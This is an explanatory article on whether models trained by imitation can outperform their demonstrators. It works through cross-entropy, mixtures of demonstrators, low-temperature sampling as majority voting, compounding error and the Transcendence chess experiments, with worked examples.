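# Can a model trained by imitation do better than its training data?

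## What imitation training is and what "better than the data" can mean

Imitation training fits a model to predict what came next at each point in records of behaviour, such as web text, chess games or logs of human drivers. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. It is also the first stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude. The model's demonstrators are the people, and any AI systems, whose behaviour is in the records.

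Imitation training pushes a model towards what its demonstrators did, good or bad, so it is not obvious that the model could ever outperform them. However, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents chess models that outplayed every player in their training data. The question is hard partly because people use "better than the data" for at least four different claims, some much easier to satisfy than others.

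### Predicting the next move

Take a model that learns chess from game records. Its input, the context, is the list of moves so far, and its output is a probability for every possible next move. During training, a program looks up the move that the player in the record made and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the context, y is the recorded move, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gave that move. The loss is zero if the probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over a very large number of moves. The average loss over all the records is the cross-entropy. Language models train the same way, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of moves.

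Suppose a chess position appears in ten recorded games. Five players castled, three pushed a pawn and two sacrificed a knight, and the sacrifice wins by force. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03 on these games, using natural logarithms. Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of 1.10. Putting 0.9 on castling and 0.05 on each of the other moves gives 1.55. Putting 0.9 on the winning sacrifice and 0.05 on each of the others gives 2.42, the highest loss of the four.

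No set of probabilities can bring the cross-entropy below 1.03, the entropy of the records. Cross-entropy is the sum of that fixed entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Neither term measures whether a move was good. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use this decomposition to argue that a language model with enough representative data approaches the actual distribution of human writing.

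### The mixture of demonstrators

When several people produced the records, the distribution that the model approaches is a blend of theirs. Zhang and colleagues write it out for k demonstrators who contribute equally, where f_i(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i answers context x with y:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f_1(y | x) + f_2(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

This blends probabilities, not moves. If Ana always castles in a certain position and Boris always sacrifices the knight, the model castles half the time and sacrifices half the time, and never plays a compromise between the two. Kang and colleagues describe conversation similarly, saying that generating a reply amounts to picking a possible speaker given the dialogue so far, then picking something that speaker would write. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights on the speakers vary with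 the context. Since lawyers are likelier than other people to comment on a question of law, the model's answer to a legal question draws mostly on lawyers.

All this is exactly true only for an idealised learner with unlimited data. In the chess records that Zhang and colleagues used, most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so there is no distribution to copy and the model has to extrapolate from similar positions. It may do this better or worse than its demonstrators would.

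For everyday conversation, though, models trained only by imitation seem to match human writing closely. Kang and colleagues had several such language models continue real conversations, some from Reddit and some from logs of people talking to chatbots. They used a score called MAUVE to compare the results with what the people had written. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable, and the models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. MAUVE compares numerical summaries of the texts made by another model, so it could miss differences that the summaries leave out.

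### Sampling and temperature

A trained model only supplies probabilities. To get a move or a sentence out of it, a program has to draw from them, and the user can reshape the probabilities before the draw. The usual control is the temperature, T. If the model gives option i the probability p_i, sampling at temperature T uses instead

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The denominator sums over all the options so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, the most likely option becomes more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. In the chess position, the probability of castling rises from 50% at T = 1 to 66% at T = 0.5 and 87% at T = 0.25, while that of the winning sacrifice falls from 20% to 11% and then to 2%. If most of the players had found the winning move, lowering T would have made the model more likely to play it.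 Lowering the temperature therefore moves outputs towards what is common among the demonstrators, which helps if the common choice is a good one.

Language models apply the formula one token at a time, which can miss the most likely whole answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs in general from applying the formula to whole answers. For example, suppose the possible answers are "ab" with probability 0.4, "ba" with 0.3 and "bb" with 0.3. The first token is "b" with probability 0.6, so sampling near temperature 0 almost always starts with "b" and produces an answer with probability 0.3, even though "ab" has probability 0.4.

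### Scoring the output

To judge whether a model does better than its data, we need a quality function r(x, y) that scores output y in context x. Zhang and colleagues define the quality of a player, human or machine, as its average score over the situations in a test and the outputs it would produce in each. For chess, they take the score from Stockfish, a strong chess program that estimates the probability of winning. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the player's accuracy.

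Suppose the chance of winning is 50% after castling, 40% after the pawn push and 100% after the sacrifice. The faithful imitator then wins 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 57% of the time at temperature 1, about 53% at T = 0.5, and about 50% near T = 0. A model that always sacrificed would win 100% of the time but have a very high cross-entropy on the data.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap between matching people and answering well. A mathematics olympiad problem has an enormous number of correct write-ups that differ in method and wording, and any one of them earns full marks. Joshi and colleagues argue that for most questions put to a language model, the aim is a high score, and the model doesn't need to reproduce the spread of the demonstrators' answers. That seems right for mathematics, where the score is easy to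 state. For an essay or a research proposal, judges may not agree on the score r, so "better" has no settled meaning until someone chooses a judge.

### Four comparisons

The table gives invented figures for four chess players who each contributed 1,000 games to a training set, and for a world champion whose games are not in the set. A chess program scored the play in every game from 0 to 100.

| Player | Mean score | Best single game |
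|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 71 |
| Boris | 50 | 78 |
| Chen | 55 | 93 |
| Dina | 65 | 88 |
| World champion (not in the data) | 90 | 99 |

The data average here is 52.5, so a model with a mean score of 54 has beaten it. This is the weakest of the claims, and it depends on how many games each player contributed. If Ana had supplied 7,000 games and the others 1,000 each, the average would drop to 45, and a model that played exactly like Boris would be "better than the data".

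The best demonstrator is Dina, with a mean of 65, so a model that averages 70 outperforms every demonstrator in the set. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence. Under their definition, the model's average quality must exceed that of the best demonstrator on the same test.

The best single example is a game in which Chen, who is not the best player, had a very good day and scored 93. The model that averages 70 may never have played a game like it. A perfect imitator playing 4,000 games at temperature 1 should produce about one as good as Chen's, just as the four players did, and someone would still have to recognise it among the other 3,999. Producing such a game on most attempts is a far stronger achievement, but "the model can do X" could often mean either.

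Finally, a model might do better than anything people have produced, which in this example means scoring above 99. How far this is from the best single example in the data depends on the collection. The gap is large for games by weak club players. It may be small for a language model, whose training text includes a good share of the best work that people have published, so beating the best example in its data would come close to advancing the field. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues found in their chess models comes from removing errors, and they say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

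### Breadth

Language models impress people partly by knowing something about everything, and this breadth is easy to mistake for higher quality. Suppose a test covers forty fields equally, and forty specialists, one per field, each score 70 in their own field and 10 in the rest, for a mean of 11.5. A model that scores 50 in every field, about the level of an average practitioner, beats all forty specialists on the test as a whole but scores lower than each of them in their own field.

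Abreu and colleagues created an extreme case of this. They simulated experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts about a fictional world and wrote more often about the topics they knew. With enough experts, a model trained on their writing answered nearly every question correctly. It far outperformed each expert on the full set of questions, but its correct answers were generally ones that some expert had already written down.

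A model that learns from many experts can answer questions that none of them could, when the answer combines facts from two fields. In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked two-step questions. The training data contained the fact needed for each step, but no simulated expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. A baseline that guessed from which names and relations tended to occur together got 20%.

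### Base models and assistants

The picture of a mixture applies to models trained only by imitation. Developers call these base models, and few members of the public use them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue. A request for a recipe may therefore produce a list of further requests.

Assistants go through further training. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had "substantial post-training" after its first stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training steps for Olmo 3, a family of language models. These models first learn to predict text, then imitate worked answers, then train on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then receive rewards for answers that a program can check. Developers often add human preferences through a reward model. People rank several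 answers to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and the assistant trains to score well with that network.

These later stages change the distribution that imitation produced. When Kang and colleagues repeated their test with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the MAUVE scores dropped substantially. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that optimising for human preferences narrows the range of human behaviour a model covers, even when people wrote all the responses in the training set.

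Later training stages can also raise a model's score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a small base model before and after training it with rewards for correct mathematics. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, the share of correct attempts rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Researchers still dispute whether such training teaches new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had. Until that is settled, a proof or program written by a current assistant is poor evidence about what imitation alone can do.

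Base models are no longer a pure case of imitating people either. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5.5's training data include text generated by other models, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text in a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens. A model that imitates the output of a reward-trained system may pick up skills that system learned from rewards. The cleanest tests of imitation therefore use records whose authors researchers can verify, such as chess games between people below a fixed rating.

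## The argument that an imitator cannot beat the average

There is a short argument that a model trained by imitation can never outperform its demonstrators. If a model copies a group of people exactly, it does well as often as they do and badly as often as they do, so its mean score equals theirs. The mean of a group is never higher than the score of its best member, so the model can't beat the best demonstrator either. The mathematics is correct, but it depends on five premises about how people train and use the model:

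1. The model's probabilities match the mixture of demonstrators exactly.
2. Users sample from those probabilities unchanged, at temperature 1, and keep whatever comes out.
3. Nothing in the prompt makes some demonstrators' behaviour likelier than others'.
4. The situations in which people use the model resemble those in the training records.
5. Training uses no information about which outputs turned out well.

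A base model sampled at temperature 1 comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an assistant does not, because its developers also trained it on ratings and rewards.

### The proof

Zhang and colleagues prove the result as the first proposition of *Transcendence*. Suppose k demonstrators contribute equally to the records, and let r_i(x) be the mean score of demonstrator i's answers in context x. The mixture averages the demonstrators' probabilities, and a mean score is the sum, over all answers, of probability times score. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the scores:

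model's mean score in x = (1/k) × [r_1(x) + … + r_k(x)]

Averaging both sides over the contexts in the test gives

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(1) + … + R(k)] ≤ max_i R(i)

where R(i) is demonstrator i's mean score on the whole test. If the four chess players from the earlier table all face the same positions, the model averages 52.5. It could only equal Dina's 65 if the other three were as good as she is.

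The proof relies on linearity, meaning that doubling an answer's probability doubles what it adds to the mean score. Sampling at a lower temperature raises the probabilities to a power, which isn't linear, so the proof no longer applies.

The proof covers any choice of test questions because Zhang and colleagues assume that every context has some chance of appearing in training and that the learner has unlimited data. With finite data, a model can be expected to match its demonstrators only in situations like the recorded ones, so the argument also requires that the model be used in such situations.

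Every known way of beating the demonstrators drops at least one premise.

| Premise | What drops it |
|---|---|
| The model matches the mixture exactly | A student model that learns what its teachers have in common without copying their random errors |
| Users sample from the probabilities unchanged | Low temperature, which approximates majority voting, or keeping the best of several outputs |
| Nothing in the prompt selects among demonstrators | Labels for success or skill, or a request to answer as an expert |
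| Use resembles training | Questions that combine facts no single demonstrator knew |
| No information about outcomes enters | Reinforcement learning on outcomes |

Some methods drop more than one of the proof's assumptions. A label that marks a game as won, for example, both selects among the records and adds information about outcomes. A model the proof doesn't cover may also do worse than the average, as the imitator did at low temperature in the chess position with the winning sacrifice.

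### People who write about what they know

Zhang and colleagues give every demonstrator the same weight on every question. They remark that a "bayesian weighting" might allow transcendence without changing the temperature, but leave the analysis to future work. This weighting sets each demonstrator's share in the model's answer to the probability that they wrote the text, as in the mixture that Abreu and colleagues use.

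A lawyer and a chemist might each score 0.9 on questions in their own field and 0.5 in the other, and write only about their own field. On a test with equal numbers of legal and chemical questions, both score 0.7. A model trained to imitate them learns its legal answers only from the lawyer and its chemical answers only from the chemist, so it scores 0.9 on the test and beats both of them. It does this with sampling at temperature 1 and no information about outcomes.

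The model still only equals the data average, because neither expert wrote anything outside their own field and the mean quality of the records is therefore also 0.9. The two averages match whatever the weights, as long as the test contains the questions in the same proportions as the records, because a perfect imitator at temperature 1 gives each answer to a question as often as the records do. Self-selection can therefore make a model better than every person who contributed, but not better than the average of what they wrote.

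Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two experts, a and b. Let g(a | x) be the probability that a is the one who wrote in context x. For the model to beat both experts, the average of

[r_a(x) − r_b(x)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)]

over the test must be positive. In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. This is necessary but not quite sufficient. The model's score works out as the mean of the two experts' scores plus half of this average, so the average has to exceed the gap between the experts' overall scores. For the lawyer and the chemist, the gap is zero and the average is 0.4, which gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If each wrote a quarter of their text about the other's field, the model would score 0.8. If each wrote only about the other's field, it would score 0.5, which is worse than either of them.

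So a lot depends on whether people keep to what they know. In the simulations by Abreu and colleagues, a setting controlled how strictly the experts did so. At the strictest value, an expert who was right about 10% of a topic wrote down each fact on it with probability 0.1, compared with 0.28 at the loosest value they tried. Accuracy was high when there were enough experts and they mostly stayed within their expertise. Abreu and colleagues also point out that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so their errors don't cancel out. Writers in law journals probably stay mostly within their expertise, unlike commenters in threads about law.

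### Errors that lead to more errors

The argument so far assumes a perfect imitator. Real imitators make small mistakes, and in tasks with many steps these can push them well below the average of their data. Suppose a model learns to drive from records of careful drivers, whose cars are nearly always in the middle of the lane. The model steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts towards the edge. The records contain few examples of a car there, so the model's next decision is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. A perfect copy would meet the same situations as its demonstrators at the same rates, but a model that fails even slightly to match the mixture in its data also meets different situations in use than in training.

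Researchers call this compounding error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the classic analysis to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, R the highest total score available, and ε the average rate at which the imitator's choices differ from the demonstrator's in situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then, up to a constant,

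demonstrator's score − imitator's score ≤ R × H × ε

The chance of at least one slip in H steps is at most H × ε, and a slip can lose at most the whole reward, R, so the expected loss is at most H × ε × R. If each step can earn one point, R equals H, and this limit grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell showed that losses this large occur even in an environment with only three possible situations.

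For example, suppose an imitator makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and earns a point for every step before its first mistake and nothing afterwards. It loses about 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake lost it only the point for that step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 points.

This calculation takes ε as given, but ε depends on how the model trains and on how much it has seen. Foster and colleagues look at models that train on the log loss, the loss used for language models. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

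demonstrator's score − imitator's score ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded episodes and N is the number of candidate models that training chooses between. The length H doesn't appear. When a model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, N need not grow with the length either. For a task that ends in a single win or loss, a longer episode then makes the guarantee no worse. When every step can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

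The imitator and the demonstrator encounter the same situations with the same probabilities until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. A candidate model that would depart from the demonstrator in one episode out of ten will almost certainly show a mismatch somewhere in fifty recorded episodes, and training can reject it. Longer episodes give the candidate more chances to depart from the demonstrator, but they also make such a model easier to detect in training.

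The loss can still grow with H² if the model has separate parameters for each step, which is rare in practice. A demonstrator who chooses at random is also harder to copy. This matters more here because a mixture of many people is random in this sense, with different players making different moves from the same position. If every step earns points, the loss for a given number of records still grows only in proportion to H, but it may shrink only with the square root of n. The number of recorded episodes needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points can then grow with H², compared with H for a predictable demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that growth in proportion to H is enough for a random demonstrator too, if no single choice can change the final score by more than a fixed amount. If the total score stays bounded however long the episode lasts, the number of episodes needed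 does not have to grow with length, although a random demonstrator still takes more data to copy.

They tested the theory by training imitators on records from an expert system in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider. They rescaled the scores so that the maximum was the same at every length. The gap between imitator and expert was about the same for 50-step and 500-step walks, and it shrank slightly with length in Beamrider. Their results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut. The proofs shown here also assume that one of the candidate models is an exact copy of the demonstrator. That is hard to believe for a language model, whose demonstrators are everyone who has written on the web.

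A commenter on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) summarises the AI researcher Yann LeCun's version of the compounding argument for language models. In this version, each token a model produces takes it slightly further from the human text it trained on, and the model treats its own output as if a person had written it. For example, ChatGPT might write in chess commentary that the queen was captured when it wasn't, and then continue as if the queen were gone. Another commenter replied that people also make such slips while writing, and then notice and fix them. The first commenter had tried asking ChatGPT whether a move was legal, and found that it hardly ever changed its answer. These are anecdotes about models from 2023. The results of Foster and colleagues suggest that training on next-token prediction doesn't inevitably cause this kind of drift, but they don't rule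 it out for any particular model.

### Copying ChatGPT

An imitator can perform far worse than its demonstrator, even when it learns from a single strong one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a cheap method, popular in 2023, of training a small open model on ChatGPT's answers. They used models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

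However, imitation did not improve the model's scores on tests with known answers, including tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before imitation and 81% afterwards, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of its answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained the difference between two learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong.

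The same model did much better, scoring 27, after imitating about 6,000 answers to questions like those in Natural Questions. This fits the premises above. The broad imitator had roughly a thousandth of the data used to first train a model to predict text, far too little to match its demonstrator, and the test questions were unlike most of the conversations it had copied. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an imitation dataset much closer in size to the original training data. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about later models that learn from much more machine-written text. It is more useful as evidence about scoring, because whether the imitator seemed to have nearly caught up with its demonstrator depended on whether crowd workers or an answer key scored it.

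### Does human data set a limit?

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. One reason is that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. The other is that existing human data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries, because these lie outside what people already know.

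Silver and Sutton give the example of a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system without contact with the world would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They argue that systems that learn from human ratings are limited in the same way, because they can't discover a strategy that their raters fail to appreciate.

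This argument seems right about errors that everyone in the data shares. If every writer believes in spirits, no weighting of their views gives Newton's laws. However, the argument is about going beyond the best ideas in the records, so a model could still beat the average, or every single contributor, as in the lawyer and chemist example. The argument also doesn't show that people have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they have written down.

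Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues against a different claim, that a model which learns to imitate human text has no reason to become smarter than the people who wrote it. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but the model has to factor 8633 to predict 89. If it can't factor and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on 89 is about 3.04. If it can factor, and the smaller prime always comes first, its loss is zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards factoring, which the writer never had to do.

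He also gives the example of a scientific paper's results section, which reports an experimental outcome that perhaps nobody could have predicted. In another example, an author spends days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes they will make. Playing those mistakes on stage doesn't make her as error-prone as the person she is playing.

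Several commenters objected that the best possible score on a training task is a poor guide to what a real model of limited size will reach. Yudkowsky himself says that such a model obviously won't learn to factor large numbers. One commenter also disputed his statement that predicting text is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also predict what they will see and hear, which has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating text can't make a model smarter than the text. His argument does rebut that claim, because the loss keeps falling as a model gets better than people at working out what comes next, so human ability isn't a natural stopping point for training.

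It shows much less about the quality of the model's samples. Suppose a model predicts perfectly how weak chess players move. To do this, it may need to work out which threats are on the board and which ones a weak player would miss, and that could take more skill than the players have. Sampled at temperature 1, it still leaves its queen hanging as often as they do, because it predicts their mistakes correctly. Zhang and colleagues' proof fully applies to this model, however much it has learned internally. The actress example illustrates the same point, since the audience sees the mistakes.

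The primes are a partial exception. Asked to complete "8633," the model gives the right factors, which the writer might not have found if asked for them. The writer's record looks superhuman only because the writer knew the answer before writing the question. Similarly, a model might produce in a minute an essay as good as one that took a person a week. In such cases, a model that copies the records faithfully can outperform the people who wrote them when they face the same question without preparation, though its output is still no better on average than the records.

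Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting text well requires understanding the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He also proposed asking a model what someone with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Because of that understanding, he argued, a good enough model could answer even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

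Sutskever's proposal drops the premise that nothing in the prompt selects among demonstrators. It also requires more than selection, because the person the prompt describes isn't in the data. The model would have to learn how people's writing changes with greater ability, then extend that pattern beyond the most able writers it has seen. Sutskever offered no experiment, and he claimed only that it should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In the same interview he said that this way of training would probably not be quite the final form of AGI (artificial general intelligence).

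## Majority voting and the chess models that outplay their training players

The proof that an imitator can't beat its best demonstrator doesn't cover sampling at a low temperature. Near temperature 0, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. For a faithful imitator, that is the answer the largest share of its demonstrators would give, so Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. They found that a model sampled this way can play better chess than any of its demonstrators.

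### Scattered mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose a position offers 13 plausible moves. Of the players in the records, 40% find the best move and 5% choose each of the other 12. A model that matches them finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the model finds the best move with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 12 × 0.0025), or 84%. As the temperature approaches 0, that probability approaches 100%.

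"Majority" is a loose word here, because most of these players chose wrongly. The best move wins with 40% of the votes because no single mistake gets more than 5%. It can win even when each voter prefers a wrong move. If Ana plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise castles, and Boris plays it 40% of the time and otherwise pushes a pawn, each is usually wrong. Their combined votes still give the best move 40% and the two mistakes 30% each. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their idea with a similar case.

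In a position with a trap, 45% of players might make the same tempting blunder, while 40% find the best move and 5% choose each of three other moves. The vote always selects the blunder because it is the most common move. The table gives the chance that the model finds the best move in each position.

| Temperature | Mistakes scattered over 12 moves | 45% make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
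| 0.5 | 84% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 38% |
| 0.1 | about 100% | 24% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the position with the trap, the model does slightly better at temperature 0.5 than at 1, because probability shifts from the three minor moves to both of the popular ones. At still lower temperatures, the model increasingly plays the blunder. Voting therefore helps when people make different mistakes, but makes things worse when enough of them make the same one.

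### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than one voter. An odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), summed over every m greater than n/2

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, this probability rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, three voters are right 65% of the time, eleven are right 75% of the time and 101 are right about 98% of the time. If p is below one half, the probability falls towards 0, and a large crowd is almost always wrong.

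Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Chess players' mistakes aren't independent, because a position that is hard for one player is usually hard for the rest. If every position offered a choice between two moves, and 90% of players chose correctly in half of the positions but only 30% did in the other half, the average player would be right 60% of the time, as in the example above. The majority of a very large crowd would be right in all of the first half and none of the second, so it would score 50%, worse than the average player. Adding voters wouldn't help, because most of them would choose wrongly in the same positions.

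The theorem is stricter than chess requires in one respect. With more than two options, the right answer can win with half the votes or fewer if it gets more than any single wrong answer, as in the position with 13 moves.

### The propositions

Zhang and colleagues prove three results about low temperature. Their Proposition 2 concerns when low-temperature sampling leads to transcendence, meaning a higher mean score than the best demonstrator's. Write R(T) for the model's mean score at temperature T, with R(0) for the vote itself, and R(i) for demonstrator i's mean score. The proposition says that

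R(0) > max_i R(i) if and only if there is some t between 0 and 1 such that R(T) > max_i R(i) for every T from 0 to t

In the proof, as T approaches 0, the model's probabilities approach the result of the vote, so its mean score approaches the vote's score. If the vote's score is above the best demonstrator's, the model's score must also be above it at some small positive temperature. Zhang and colleagues print a softmax of the probabilities rather than their logarithms, which at T = 0.5 would give 14% instead of the 84% above. Both versions have the same limit, so the proof works with either. The proposition doesn't establish when the vote is good, but the other two describe cases in which it is.

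Proposition 3 considers a single demonstrator who picks uniformly from all the options with probability ρ and otherwise picks a best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any ρ between 0 and 1, a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the demonstrator. For example, if there are 13 moves with one best, and the demonstrator picks at random nine times out of ten, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/13, or about 17%, and each of the others has about 7%. The vote picks the best move every time, so a model trained on this demonstrator can play perfectly.

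In Proposition 4, several demonstrators each know a different part of the subject. Each is perfect in their own part and guesses uniformly everywhere else, and the test covers at least two of the parts. If forty such specialists took a test with ten options per question that covered their fields equally, each would score 1/40 + (39/40 × 0.1), or 12.25%. On every question the right answer would get 12.25% of the votes and each wrong answer 9.75%, so the vote would score 100%. The vote is needed because these specialists also answer questions outside their fields, unlike the lawyer and the chemist earlier.

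Both cases depend on errors being spread evenly among the wrong answers. People who don't know an answer seldom guess evenly, and if a third of the specialists shared one misconception about chemistry, their answer would easily outvote the one chemist's. The propositions also assume unlimited data. If the right answer gets 12.25% of the votes and each wrong one gets 9.75%, a learner would need well over a thousand recorded answers to the same question to reliably tell the right answer from even one wrong one.

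### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its users' games. Lichess rates players from their results using Glicko-2, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win. A player rated 1000 is a weak amateur. Zhang and colleagues made three training sets from about a billion games played between January and October 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on each set, and named the models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500.

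The models learned from the text of the games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. They had no player ratings, list of rules or picture of the board, so the task was something like blindfold chess. Each record ends with the game's result, but this comes after the last move, so a model can't use it to choose moves.

Zhang and colleagues rated the models on the Lichess scale by having them play the chess program Stockfish at levels 1, 3 and 5, with Stockfish given a tenth of a second per move. To rate Stockfish itself, they had it play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, which are networks that imitate human players. This put the three levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. They tried temperatures from 0.001, which is nearly a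 pure vote, up to 1.5.

At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 about 1500, which put them about 450 and 200 points above the best players in their training data. Both models outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not outperform the best players in its data at any temperature.

The vote was over characters, which is slightly different from a vote over moves. Suppose 30% of players would castle, written "O-O", while 20% would play the knight move "Nf3" and another 20% the knight move "Nc3". The most likely first character is "N", so near temperature 0 the model plays a knight move with 20% support instead of castling. Karan and Du make the same point about tokens and whole answers. The rule about illegal moves also put low temperatures at a disadvantage, since a model that produces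 an illegal move at 0.001 will nearly always produce the same one on all five attempts. ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 did well despite both problems.

### Where the improvement comes from

To find out what the lower temperature changed, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games, of about 38 moves each, that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For every move played, they sampled 100 moves from the same model in the same position at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one. They also checked how often the model's move was among those that Stockfish ranked highest.

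| Temperature | Mean chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Voting raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move (95% confidence interval ±0.17). Zhang and colleagues found that this average came mostly from large gains in relatively few positions, some of them above 5 points, and that the temperature made little difference elsewhere. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and only one move, a rook move, avoids losing a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model settles on that move.

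This fits how weak players lose. They play sensible moves for a while and then make one serious mistake. A player who avoids serious mistakes on 95% of moves gets through a 40-move game without one only 13% of the time, while a player who avoids them on 99% of moves does so 67% of the time. At this level, a player can gain several hundred rating points by making fewer serious mistakes, without finding brilliant moves.

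Temperature can matter even more for a stronger network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a chess network with a rating of 2268 when it always played its first choice and 1367 when it sampled its moves at temperature 1. The ratings come from separate tournaments, so the gap is only rough. It still suggests that a low temperature helps any network whose first choice is usually much better than its other candidates, whether or not it was trained on the games of many amateurs.

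The table also tests the assumption behind Proposition 3. If weak players were perfect players who made uniformly random mistakes, the vote would find the best move every time. ChessFormer 1000 agreed with Stockfish's first choice in only 30% of positions at temperature 0.001. Some disagreements must be harmless, because a position often has several good moves, but the low agreement still suggests that weak players' most popular move is often inferior, which voting can't correct.

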